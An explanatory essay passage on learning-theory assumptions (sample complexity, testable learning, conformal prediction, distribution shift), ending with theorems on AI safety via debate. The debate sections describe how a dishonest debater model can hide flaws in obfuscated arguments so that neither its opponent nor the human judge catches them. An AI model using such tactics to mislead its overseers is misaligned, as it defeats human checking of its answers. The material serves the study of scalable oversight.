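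The theorem also covers methods for choosing between learners, such as cross-validation, in which a researcher holds back some of the data and picks the learner that predicts it best. According to *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), scientists who prefer this method are implicitly assuming that some problems are more likely than others.

The average in the theorem gives every labelling equal weight, and almost all labellings have no pattern. Of all the ways to label 1,024 inputs, fewer than one in $2^{99}$ has a description at least 100 bits shorter than the plain list of labels. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) argue in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* that a bias towards compressible labellings is therefore enough for a learner to succeed on all interesting problems. This bias is still an assumption, but a very weak one. It helps explain why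 learning works at all, but working out how many examples a particular problem needs requires stronger assumptions.

### What a perfect hypothesis is worth

Suppose the learner chooses from a finite list $H$ of hypotheses, and both the examples and the future cases are independent draws from the same distribution. Under realizability, one hypothesis on the list makes no errors, so the learner can discard any hypothesis after a single mistake. A hypothesis with true error above $\varepsilon$ survives $n$ examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is less than $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. To keep the chance that any such hypothesis survives below $\delta$, it is enough to have

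$$n \geq \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

Theorists call learning without realizability agnostic. Even the best hypothesis may then make mistakes, so the learner has to measure error rates and compare them. Solving the capacity bound for the number of examples, and allowing for errors in both directions, shows that all the measurements are within $\varepsilon$ of the truth with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

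$$n \geq \frac{\ln(2|H|) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $2^{100}$ hypotheses, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 99% confidence, the first formula gives about 74,000 examples and the second about 37 million. The agnostic learner's guarantee is also weaker, because even if every measured error is within 0.1 percentage points of the true error, the hypothesis with the lowest measured error may be 0.2 points worse than the best one. Guaranteeing a difference of at most 0.1 points takes about 149 million examples.

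The large difference comes from dividing by $\varepsilon^2$ instead of $\varepsilon$. If one coin never lands heads and another lands heads about once in 1,000 flips, a few thousand flips will usually tell them apart. If one coin lands heads 50% of the time and the other 49.9%, it takes on the order of a million flips.

A theorist who doubts realizability can weaken the assumption, rather than drop it, by adding hypotheses to the list. Going from $2^{100}$ to $2^{200}$ hypotheses raises the first requirement only from 74,000 to 143,000 examples, although searching the longer list may take far more computation.

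In this setting, the learner can also use the data to test realizability. The proof of the first formula shows that, with 99% confidence, any hypothesis that fits all 74,000 examples has a true error of at most 0.1%, whether or not the list contains a perfect hypothesis. Realizability only guarantees that the learner will find a hypothesis that fits. If none fits, the assumption was false. An agent whose actions affect what it observes has no such simple check.

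### Between the two rates

Most real data fall between these two cases. In 2004 Alexandre Tsybakov analysed a condition that covers the range between them, building on earlier work with Enno Mammen. Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that an input $x$ has the label "yes". Inputs with $\eta(x)$ close to 1/2 are the hard ones, because their labels are almost coin flips. Tsybakov's condition limits how common they are:

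$$\Pr\left(|\eta(X) - \tfrac12| \leq t\right) \leq C\,t^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}.$$

Here $C$ is a constant and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. If the best possible classifier is on a finite list, the gap between the learner's error and that classifier's error shrinks as $n^{-1/(2-\alpha)}$.

| α | Share of inputs with η within t of 1/2 | Rate | Examples for an excess error of 0.001, ignoring constants |
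|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | $n^{-1/2}$ | 1,000,000 |
| 1/2 | At most proportional to $t$ | $n^{-2/3}$ | 32,000 |
| 2/3 | At most proportional to $t^2$ | $n^{-3/4}$ | 10,000 |
| 1 | None, for small enough $t$ | $n^{-1}$ | 1,000 |

For instance, $\alpha$ is 1/2 if $\eta$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The fast rate at $\alpha = 1$ still allows labels to be wrong, say 20% of the time, as long as no input has a label that is close to a coin flip.

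The exponent comes from comparing the extra mistakes a worse classifier makes with the variation due to chance. Under the condition, a classifier whose error is $e$ above that of the best one disagrees with the best one on at most about a fraction $e^\alpha$ of inputs. Only examples on which the two disagree help to tell them apart. Over $n$ examples, the worse classifier makes about $ne$ extra mistakes, while chance shifts this difference by about $\sqrt{ne^\alpha}$. The learner can identify the worse classifier when $ne$ is the larger of these two quantities, which happens once $e$ exceeds $n^{-1/(2-\alpha)}$.

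A learner that picks the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes achieves this rate without knowing $\alpha$. But the user usually doesn't know $\alpha$, because each input typically comes with just one label, which gives little information about $\eta(x)$. The user therefore can't tell how good the result is.

### When computation is the obstacle

Some learning problems need few examples but an enormous amount of computation. A standard case is learning a halfspace, a rule that multiplies each of $d$ features by a weight and compares the sum with a threshold. A bank might use such a rule to approve loans. A number of examples proportional to $d$ is enough to learn a halfspace, whatever the distribution of the inputs. The table shows how long it takes to find a rule whose error is within $\varepsilon$ of the best halfspace's.

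| Labels | Inputs | Best known running time |
|---|---|---|
| Some halfspace fits perfectly | Any distribution | Polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$ |
| Arbitrary errors | Any distribution | Exponential in $d$ |
| Arbitrary errors | Gaussian | About $d^{1/\varepsilon^2}$ |
| Each label wrong with probability at most some $\eta_0 < 1/2$ | Gaussian | Polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$, if the threshold is zero |

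Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022) point out in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* that, despite decades of research, nobody has found an algorithm for the second row that is substantially faster than $2^d$. But if the inputs are Gaussian, the running time is polynomial in $d$ for any fixed $\varepsilon$.

This is feasible only in theory. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the exponent is around 100. If it is exactly 100, the Gaussian algorithm beats $2^d$ steps only above about 1,000 features, where both need more than $2^{990}$ steps. A much faster algorithm is unlikely. *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) cites reductions from lattice problems to this one, so such an algorithm would threaten the learning-with-errors (LWE) assumption in cryptography.

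One way to reach a practical running time is to accept a weaker result. With Gaussian inputs, a polynomial-time algorithm can find a rule whose error is at most a constant multiple of the best halfspace's, plus $\varepsilon$. The other is to assume more about the noise. The last row of the table assumes Massart noise, in which an adversary can choose the probability that each input's label is wrong, up to the limit $\eta_0$.

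### Algorithms that adapt to the data

An adaptive algorithm achieves the better bound if the strong assumption holds and a safe one if it does not. The best-studied examples involve bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among $K$ options and sees only the loss of the option it chose, as when a website tries out advertisements. The learner's regret is how much more it loses over $T$ rounds than it would have by always choosing the option that is best on average.

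If each option's losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the lowest achievable regret over $T$ rounds grows like the sum of $\log T/\Delta_i$ over the inferior options, where $\Delta_i$ is how much worse option $i$ is on average than the best option. If an adversary sets the losses, it grows like $\sqrt{KT}$, where $K$ is the number of options. *Tsallis-INF* (Zimmert and Seldin, 2018) gives an algorithm that achieves both rates with the same settings in both cases.

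The algorithm keeps an estimate $L_i$ of the total loss of each option. It divides every loss it sees by the probability with which it chose that option, which corrects for trying some options rarely. In round $t$ it chooses option $i$ with probability

$$w_i = \frac{4}{\eta_t^2 (L_i - x)^2}, \qquad \eta_t = \frac{2}{\sqrt{t}},$$

where $x$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With random losses, an inferior option's total exceeds the best one's by about $\Delta t$, so its probability is about $1/(\Delta^2 t)$. If $\Delta = 0.1$, this is 1% in round 10,000 and 0.01% in round 1,000,000. The regret from these choices adds up to about $(\ln T)/\Delta$.

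The table gives the proven bounds for two options with a gap of 0.1 and losses between 0 and 1.

| Losses | 1 million rounds | 100 million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Set by an adversary | 5,658 | 56,570 |
| Random | 747 | 950 |

The guarantee also weakens gradually between the two cases. If the losses are random but someone alters them by a total of up to 1,000 over a million rounds, the bound is about 2,400. The protection also adds little to the bound when the losses are random. With a refined loss estimate, the leading term in that case is within a factor of two of the best possible.

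Earlier algorithms started with a method for random losses, tested whether the losses fit that assumption, and switched permanently to a method for adversarial losses if they did not. This added a logarithmic factor to the regret against an adversary, and the algorithm needed $T$ as an input. Zimmert and Seldin also showed that Thompson sampling, a popular method designed for random losses, can have almost linear regret in some adversarial settings.

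*A Best-of-Both-Worlds Proof for Tsallis-INF without Fenchel Conjugates* (Lee and Orabona, 2025) later gave a short proof of the guarantee. The constants depend a lot on the proof. For a closely related version, the textbook *Online Learning* (2019) proves bounds of 32,000 and about 38,000 for the two options over a million rounds. The larger bound is for random losses, so the better rate gives the worse bound over this many rounds.

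Getting the best of both worlds is impossible for some stricter goals, such as competing with whichever option turns out best in each run. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026), on learners that choose several options at once, notes that bounding the regret against every fixed option does not bound the regret against the best option in each run, which is larger. For example, if two options each lose 1 or 0 on their own fair coin flips, neither is better on average, but after a million rounds the luckier one's total loss will typically be about 280 below the average.

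Another task is to experiment first and then recommend one option. The proof in *Best of both worlds* (2026) uses two environments, one with random losses and one adversarial, that look almost alike but have different best options. To achieve the optimal guarantee for random losses, the learner must recommend one option with near certainty, and that option is the wrong one in the adversarial environment.

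Adaptive algorithms improve the outcome, but the user still needs a test to know whether the better bound holds. In the example, a user who can't rule out an adversary can count only on a regret of at most 5,658, even if the true regret is far lower.

### Testing the assumption before trusting the learner

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan proposed pairing each learner with a test of its assumption about the inputs. This approach, called testable learning, has two requirements:

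- Completeness: if the inputs follow the assumed distribution, the test accepts with probability at least 3/4.
- Soundness: for any distribution of labelled examples that the test accepts with probability at least 1/4, the learner finds, with high probability, a rule whose error is at most $\varepsilon$ above the best in its class.

Repeating the test can move the two thresholds as close to 1 and 0 as the user likes.

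Passing the test guarantees that the data have the properties the learner's proof needs. It does not show that the inputs are Gaussian, because no finite sample can. Gollakota, Klivans and Kothari (2022) explain why in *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning*. Someone could draw a long list of points from a Gaussian and sample only from that list. If the list is much longer than the square of the sample size, the sample will almost never contain a repeat, so it will look exactly like a Gaussian one.

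For halfspaces, the test compares the data's moments, which are averages of products of features, with those of a standard Gaussian. In a standard Gaussian, each feature has an average square of 1 and an average fourth power of 3. A feature that is always 1 or −1 has the same average square, but its average fourth power is 1, so the test rejects it. With 100 features, the test would have to check about 4.6 million products of up to four factors, and the proofs need products of far more than four.

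Matching moments are enough because every halfspace lies between two polynomials, one never below it and one never above it, whose averages under the Gaussian differ by very little. Gollakota and colleagues call these sandwiching polynomials. A polynomial's average depends only on moments, so if the data have nearly the same moments as a Gaussian, the two averages stay close together, with the halfspace's average between them. A learner that fits polynomials to the data therefore still works.

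The guarantee is relative to the best rule in the class, so the learner's error may still be high. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan give the example of a learner whose rule is wrong on 25% of fresh examples. Perhaps no halfspace has an error below 24%, or perhaps a nearly perfect one exists and the learner missed it because the inputs were not Gaussian. Measuring the error on fresh examples gives 25% in both cases, but the test can distinguish them.

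### What the test costs

For halfspaces, the test adds almost no running time. The algorithm of Gollakota and colleagues takes about $d^{1/\varepsilon^2}$ steps including the test, essentially the same as the best learner without one. *An Efficient Tester-Learner for Halfspaces* (2023) gave the first versions that run in fully polynomial time, but with a weaker error guarantee when the label errors are arbitrary. Two later papers simplified the output. *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) returns a halfspace instead of a complicated polynomial rule, with the same $1/\varepsilon^2$ in the exponent. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) adds a test, for learners that can query the labels of inputs they choose.

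For other classes, testing is much harder than learning. A monotone function is one whose output never drops from 1 to 0 when an input bit changes from 0 to 1. If the $d$ input bits are uniformly random, an algorithm can learn one in about $2^{\sqrt d}$ steps for fixed $\varepsilon$. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan proved that any combination of learner and test needs about $2^d$ steps. For 100 input bits, ignoring constants, learning takes $2^{10}$ steps, while learning with a test takes $2^{100}$.

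They proved a similar result for convex sets with Gaussian inputs. The samples again come only from a long list of points drawn from the Gaussian. In many dimensions, hardly any point lies in the convex hull of the others, so a convex set can include or exclude most of them in any pattern. A learner can't predict which unseen points are in the set, and the test can't detect that the samples come from a list until it has received a large share of the list.

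Goel and colleagues extended testing to assumptions about the labels. Their algorithm checks for Massart noise and runs in polynomial time if the error probability is below 1/2 by a fixed margin. Users can run it first and switch to a slower learner only if it rejects.

An assumption may make learning easy but take too much computation to test. If we assume the labels are coin flips, learning is trivial because every rule is wrong half the time. But a tester must certify that no halfspace predicts the labels better than chance. If the learning with errors (LWE) problem is sufficiently hard, some labels that follow a hidden halfspace slightly more than half the time cannot be distinguished from coin flips in polynomial time.

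Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2026), in *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise*, removed the restriction to a threshold of zero. Other thresholds can make one label rare, and the running time rises to $d$ raised to a power of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. They also give evidence that the resources needed for testing must grow quickly as the noise approaches 1/2, even when the threshold is near zero.

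A related problem shows how much a small error in an assumption can matter. Before training, a user may want to check whether any halfspace fits the labels. *Distribution-Free Halfspace Testing with Samples* (2026) proves that, without an assumption about the inputs, this check takes as many examples as learning a halfspace. *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where the inputs are almost, but not exactly, standard Gaussian.

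| Assumption about the inputs | Examples needed | With a million features, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian | About $\sqrt d$ | 1,000 |
| Gaussian, with slightly different variances in different directions | At least $d^{2/3}$ | 10,000 |
| None | About $d$ | 1,000,000 |

A tester falls in the second row if even a tiny difference in variance is permitted. Chen and colleagues also designed a tester that can report that the inputs don't match the distribution it assumes. Its other answers are reliable for any distribution, and it uses about $d^{2/3}$ labels, all for inputs that it selects.

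### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts an interval around a model's prediction and guarantees that the interval contains the true value with a chosen probability, such as 95%. It requires only the weak assumption that the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the examples and the new case is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable.

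*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple version. A researcher trains any model on part of the data and records its errors on the rest. With 99 recorded errors, the interval for a new case extends above and below the model's prediction by the 95th smallest error. The new case's error is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks among these errors, so it falls within the interval at least 95% of the time. The proof holds even if the model is bad, but the intervals are then wide.

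The 95% is an average over all cases. In an example from Barber and colleagues, a doctor gives each patient an interval for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. If 5% of the patients are under 25, the intervals could be wrong for all of them and still reach 95% by being right for everyone else.

Each patient would like a prediction interval that has at least a 95% chance of containing the outcome for people exactly like them. If the features vary continuously, any method that guarantees this without further assumptions must give intervals of infinite expected length for almost every patient. This is because no earlier patient had exactly the same features, and the outcome could jump suddenly at that point. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) gives a new proof of this result, based on the limits of statistical tests.

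Barber and colleagues proved that even if the guarantee only has to hold for every group that makes up at least 10% of patients, no method can do much better than using 99.5% intervals for everyone. If all the failures fell within one group containing 10% of patients, a 0.5% failure rate overall would be 5% within that group. With normally distributed errors, 99.5% intervals are only 43% wider than 95% intervals, but they can be far wider if large errors are more common. A finite interval also requires at least 199 recorded errors instead of 19.

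Better guarantees are possible for groups chosen in advance, such as men under 25, if each group has enough examples. Per-patient guarantees are possible in the limit of unlimited data if we assume that outcomes change smoothly with the features. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) surveys other relaxations, including one that assumes the errors come from a mixture of distributions.

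By contrast, assuming independent draws instead of exchangeability gains very little. *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction* (2025) describes a result by Ilia Nouretdinov and colleagues showing that the stronger assumption hardly improves predictions, though it may help to detect anomalies. Exchangeability is therefore the better assumption for prediction.

In some problems, even the average guarantee cannot be achieved. Doctors may want to know how much a treatment would help a particular patient, but nobody can observe the same patient's outcome both with and without it. Tao, Zhou and Yang (2026) proved in *Impossibility of Distribution-Free Predictive Inference for Individual Treatment Effects* that intervals for the difference between these two outcomes must have infinite expected length under the standard assumptions of causal inference. Methods that seem to work must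 therefore make additional assumptions.

### When deployment differs from the data

All of these methods depend on past data. Testable learning assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the training examples, and conformal prediction assumes that the new case is exchangeable with the old ones. A bandit algorithm keeps learning during use, so its adversarial guarantee holds even if the losses change. But the guarantee is only that the algorithm will do nearly as well as the best single option over the whole period, which may be a poor standard if a different option becomes best halfway through.

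*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) extends testing to deployment inputs whose distribution may differ from that of the training inputs. The learner gets labelled training examples and unlabelled deployment inputs. It either rejects or returns a rule with a guaranteed bound on its error in deployment, and it must return a rule if the two sets of inputs have the same distribution. For example, the learner may narrow down the weights of a halfspace until all the remaining candidates agree on nearly every Gaussian input. It then checks that few deployment inputs fall where the candidates disagree.

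A rejected batch may contain many inputs that the rule could handle. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) shows how to turn a learner that rejects whole batches into one that rejects individual inputs.

A learner cannot tell from unlabelled inputs whether the correct labels still follow the same rule. Klivans and colleagues account for this with $\lambda$, the smallest total of training error and deployment error that any one rule in the class can achieve. If the best such rule is wrong on 1% of training cases and 4% of deployment cases, $\lambda$ is 5%. They proved that no learner of this kind can guarantee an error much below a constant multiple of $\lambda$.

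The problem is worse when a single mistake can be arbitrarily large. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) proves that some assumption about the deployment labels is unavoidable for models that predict numbers, because deployment may include a very rare, extreme input, and the training data carry no information about its correct label.

Developers can also monitor a system after deployment if they eventually learn the true outcomes. *WATCH* (2025) treats exchangeability as a hypothesis to test continuously. The monitor ranks each new error among the old ones, and if the data are exchangeable, all ranks are equally likely. A run of extreme ranks is evidence that the data are no longer exchangeable.

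Such a monitor can miss a change. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) constructs a shift that leaves every rank equally likely, so no test based on the ranks can detect it. For example, suppose a model predicts blood pressures 5 points too high and then starts to predict them 5 points too low. A monitor that records only the size of each error will not detect the change.

These limits matter when developers train an AI system on questions people can check and then use it on questions people cannot check. Developers can collect as many of the harder questions as they like and compare them with the training questions. But without answers to the harder questions, they cannot estimate $\lambda$, because a rule that matches human answers on the easier questions may not match the truth on the harder ones.

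## How do the theorems on AI debate trade assumptions for bounds?

Theorists who study AI debate usually call the two debating models Alice and Bob. Alice proposes and defends an answer, Bob looks for flaws in it, and a human judge decides who wins.

The earliest theorem, from 2018, assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Most later theorems drop this assumption but need new ones about the debaters' arguments.

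### Debaters with unlimited computing power

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) models the human judge as a polynomial-time algorithm. On its own, such a judge can answer only fairly easy questions. If an AI model supplies an answer with evidence, the judge can also settle NP problems, whose solutions are easy to check. Each further round of argument and counterargument extends the range of questions the judge can settle. With polynomially many statements and optimal play, debate can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

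One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below $2^{100}$ and how many of them are below $2^{99}$. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half of the range is wrong. Bob names that half, Alice splits it again, and after 100 rounds a single number remains. The judge only has to do some addition and test whether one number is prime, instead of testing about $10^{30}$.

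However, Bob has to know which count is wrong to name the correct half, and he may have to count the primes himself to find out. The theorem allows for this by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues called their complexity results "analogies only" and based the proposal on the empirical claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

### The obfuscated-arguments problem

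This claim can fail if the debaters' computing power is limited. In 2020 Beth Barnes described the obfuscated-arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater makes an argument with a flaw that neither debater can find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) illustrates the problem with factoring.

Let $x$ be the product of two large random primes, and suppose Alice claims that $x$ is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and $x$ into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob must choose an interval to dispute, which Alice then divides further. Bob can use a fast test to check that $x$ is not prime, so he knows that Alice is wrong about some interval. But to find out which, he would have to factor $x$, and no efficient way to do this on a conventional computer is known. Alice doesn't know the factors either, but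 she can make her claims without them.

Bob can still guess which subclaim is false. If Alice splits every claim into $q$ subclaims, only one of them false, and the debate goes $d$ levels deep, he reaches the flaw with probability $1/q^d$. With ten subclaims and five levels, that probability is 1 in 100,000.

A judge could reject every argument that might hide such a flaw, but would then also reject many honest arguments. Barnes makes this point in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a forum post that summarizes the paper. In her view, the problem was always completeness, not soundness.

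### Writing out the whole argument

In their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoided the problem by requiring Alice to write out every step of her argument. Bob names one wrong step, which he can find because he can check each step himself, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

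If people always answer the same question in the same way, one human judgment is enough, and the debaters' work is roughly proportional to $T\log T$, where $T$ is the number of steps. These bounds also require that Alice can write out a complete argument that a person could judge step by step. For a large piece of software, Alice would have to document how and why every part works. So debate can't help with claims that a model has good evidence for but cannot justify in full.

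Real human answers vary, which requires another assumption. Suppose Alice says that 70% of people would answer "yes" to some question when the true figure is 69.9%. One such error hardly matters, but over thousands of steps these errors can add up and change the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the computation is $K$-Lipschitz, meaning that if the probability of each human answer changes by at most $\delta$, the probability of the final result changes by less than $K\delta$.

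At each step, Alice states the probability of a "yes" answer, and the debaters jointly generate a random number that decides the answer. Bob can stop the debate at any step and challenge Alice's probability. The judge then collects many independent human answers to the question at that step and compares the share of "yes" answers with Alice's probability. Alice's errors can matter once they reach about $1/K$, and detecting an error of that size takes on the order of $K^2$ human answers. The protocol accepts true claims with probability at least 3/5 and false ones with probability at most 2/5.

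Every $T$-step computation is $K$-Lipschitz for some $K$ proportional to $T$. Without a stronger assumption, the bound on the number of human judgments is of order $T^2$, which is worse than asking people about every step. The protocol saves human effort only if $K$ is well below $\sqrt T$.

A majority vote illustrates this requirement. If $T$ people vote and each vote is close to a coin flip, $K$ is about $0.8\sqrt T$, so debate saves nothing. If two thirds are certain to vote "yes" and the rest are certain to vote "no", $K$ is at most about 4 for any $T$, because about a quarter of the "yes" votes would have to change to reverse the result.

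### What the constants cost

Even in the best case, the published protocol needs an enormous number of judgments. It sets $d = 150K$, where $d$ controls the required precision and has nothing to do with depth, and the judge collects

$$r = 192\,d^2 \ln 100$$

answers. For $K = 1$, $d$ is 150 and $r$ is about 20 million.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI model that reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. One debater, Alice, says that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in one study, and the other, Bob, disagrees. With the published constants, about 20 million people would have to assess the study to settle the disagreement. Running the whole computation with human answers takes at most $T$ judgments, so debate saves effort only if the review would otherwise need more than about 20 million judgments.

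The constants are loose. The judge has to measure the share of "yes" answers to within 1/600, and by a standard bound on sampling error, about 950,000 answers would be enough to do this with 99% confidence. The authors also proved the theorem in Lean, using a slightly different protocol with other constants, and they advise readers to trust those in case of doubt. The figure of 20 million therefore applies to one published version, and better versions may need fewer answers. But the number still grows with $K^2$, so a computation with $K = 10$ needs 100 times as many answers as one with $K = 1$.

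### Letting Bob be uncertain

The 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues returns to splitting claims into subclaims. In its protocol, prover-estimator debate, Bob estimates how likely each of Alice's subclaims is to be true, instead of having to find the flaw. Alice picks one, says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim further. At the lowest level, a human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true.

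Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. His estimate is right on average whichever one Alice picks, so she can't gain by challenging it.

In every round, the protocol compares Bob's estimate for the current claim with the estimate implied by his estimates for its subclaims. Alice gains reward if she predicted the direction of the discrepancy correctly and loses reward if she predicted it incorrectly. She also gets a small initial reward that depends on how well her answer agrees with Bob's first estimate.

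The assumption about Alice's argument is stability. An argument is $\rho$-stable if errors of at most $\varepsilon$ in the probabilities of the subclaims change the probability of the main claim by at most $\rho\varepsilon$. A small $\rho$ means that the conclusion does not depend heavily on any few subclaims. The corrected theorem has two parts:

- Completeness: if an honest Alice can answer every subclaim and her argument is $\rho$-stable at each of its $d$ levels, her expected payoff is at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, whatever Bob does.
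- Soundness: for every strategy Alice might use, there is a strategy for Bob that limits her average payoff to less than $c/\rho^{d+1} + \eta$. Here $c$ is the share of questions she answers correctly, and $\eta$ is an error term that Bob can shrink by computing more.

In the completeness proof, stability limits how well Bob can hide a lie. Suppose $\rho = 4$ and Bob's estimate for a true claim is 80 percentage points too low. To stay consistent, he must be at least 20 points off on some subclaim, then at least 5 points off at the next level. The errors Alice can expose may shrink by a factor of four each round, but the protocol also multiplies the stakes by four. If Bob avoids inconsistencies until the end, he loses four times as much to the human judge as he gained by lying at the start.

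The soundness proof starts with a Bob who guesses uniformly, then adjusts his estimates whenever a test based on Alice's own strategy can distinguish them from the truth. This process stops after a limited number of adjustments, so a suitable Bob exists and does not need vastly more computation than Alice. But the process uses the correct answers, so nobody can run it to build Bob, and developers would have to rely on training to find him.

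The bound on Bob's computation is proportional to $q\,2^{3q}nd^2/\eta^2$, where $n$ is the length of the question. The factor $2^{3q}$ is 512 for three subclaims per step and about a billion for ten. For 99 subclaims it has 90 digits, so the guarantee is useful only for arguments with few subclaims per step. The payoffs are also small. With $\rho = 4$ and $d = 5$, an honest Alice is guaranteed a payoff of only 1/4,096, on a scale where the last round is worth up to 1, and $\eta$ must be even smaller.

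These bounds guarantee a level of accuracy after training. If each assumption about Alice's arguments fails on at most 1% of questions, and $\eta$ and the debaters' remaining room for improvement are each below 1% of the honest payoff, then Alice answers more than 95% of questions correctly. This accuracy is an average over a distribution of questions, so some individual answers may still be wrong.

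### How the first definition of stability failed

The main theorem was wrong in the paper's first version, which used conditional probabilities. After Bob estimated the probability of one subclaim, the protocol used that probability to draw a random answer, and Bob made his next estimate given that answer. Stability limited the effect of small errors in these conditional estimates.

For example, Alice might make a false claim that depends on two subclaims, exactly one of which is true, and neither debater can tell which. If the random answer to the first is "true", Bob must say that the second is certainly false. But the random answer reveals nothing about the subclaims, so the second is still true half the time. Alice can challenge Bob's estimate of 0% and gain 50 points on average, without knowing which subclaim is false. If Bob says 50% instead, his estimates imply a 25% chance that both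 subclaims are true, which contradicts his correct view that the main claim is false.

A July 2026 revision replaced conditional probabilities with marginal ones. A marginal probability is the chance Bob gives a subclaim without assuming any answers to the others. In the example, both marginal probabilities are 50%. These estimates are right on average, so Alice gains nothing by challenging them.

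Repairing the theorem also required changing the definition of stability. The new definition is a stronger assumption about the argument, because Bob can now correlate his errors. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and all 99 do. If every conditional estimate is within 10 points of the truth, the chance that the majority is wrong is less than one in a billion. With marginal estimates, Bob can claim a 20% chance that 50 of the papers, chosen at random, all fail to support the claim. This lowers the estimate for each paper by only about 10 points but the estimate for the main claim by 20, so $\rho$ is about 2.

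### Assumptions for safety and assumptions for usefulness

Only the completeness part of the theorem assumes stability. If Alice's argument is unstable, Bob can still stop her from earning a reward for a false answer. But an honest Alice may also fail to earn a reward for a true one, so instability makes the system less useful but not less safe.

For example, suppose a mathematical proof has 99 correct steps and its conclusion needs all of them. Bob can say that exactly one step is wrong and that each is equally likely to be the one. The probability he gives each step is then off by only about 1 percentage point, but the probability he gives the conclusion is off by 100, so $\rho$ is 99. Barnes objected that stability rules out arguments of this kind, in which errors can accumulate. The theorem still covers them under the corrected definition, but with 99 subclaims per step, debate takes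 as much work as searching the whole argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use debate only for claims that rest on evidence. This would help if most important questions separate cleanly into these two types of claim, but nobody knows whether they do.

Several other assumptions are necessary for safety:

- Bob must be close to his best response to Alice. If training leaves him weak, Alice can earn a high payoff with false answers.
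- Bob must have access to what Alice knows. In the comments on the forum post, Irving says that arguments Bob can't defend against are to be expected if Alice is a stronger or very different model.
- Human answers at the lowest level must be right. A bias that affects all judges would mislead the protocol.

The distinction between safety and usefulness also depends on how developers obtain stability. In the method proposed in the first version of the paper, Alice supports each claim with many independent pieces of evidence and takes a majority vote. If the pieces share a hidden flaw, the vote can make a false claim look well supported, so safety rests on an assumption of independence that the protocol does not check. The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* examines this gap, which the paper had listed as an open problem.

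### A protocol that checks its own assumption

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol with stronger guarantees for the same class of arguments. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. Bob calculates $\rho$ for this step of the argument. If $\rho$ exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, and the debate continues on it until it reaches a question for the human judge.

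Bob gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more, so that any set of subclaims whose errors would change Alice's conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. Li and colleagues define $\rho$ as the smallest total weight over all subclaims that meets this condition. Complexity theorists call this quantity fractional block sensitivity, and it equals the $\rho$ in the corrected stability definition. Bob uses weights that add up to $\rho$ and picks a subclaim at random, each with probability equal to its weight divided by $\rho$.

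If Alice's claim is false, her wrong answers must be enough to change the conclusion, so their total weight is at least 1. Bob therefore picks one of them with probability at least $1/\rho$. The same reasoning applies at each level, so he reaches a false answer at the bottom with probability at least $1/\rho^d$. Repeating the debate on the order of $\rho^d \log n$ times makes it very unlikely that a false claim goes undetected.

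The majority vote over 99 papers shows how much $\rho$ can vary. If Alice says that 50 papers support her claim, one false answer could overturn the majority, so Bob must give each of the 50 a weight of 1, for a total of 50. If she says that 66 do, at least 17 of her answers must be false to overturn the majority, so a weight of 1/17 each is enough, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9 (rounded to 4 in the table).

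| Papers that Alice says support her claim | $\rho$ | $\rho^5$, for a debate five levels deep |
|---|---|---|
| 50 of 99 | 50 | 312.5 million |
| 66 of 99 | 4 | 1,024 |
| 99 of 99 | 2 | 32 |

Searching the whole argument would involve $99^5$ questions, about 9.5 billion. A bare majority at every level reduces this by a factor of only 30, while a two-thirds majority reduces it by a factor of more than 9 million.

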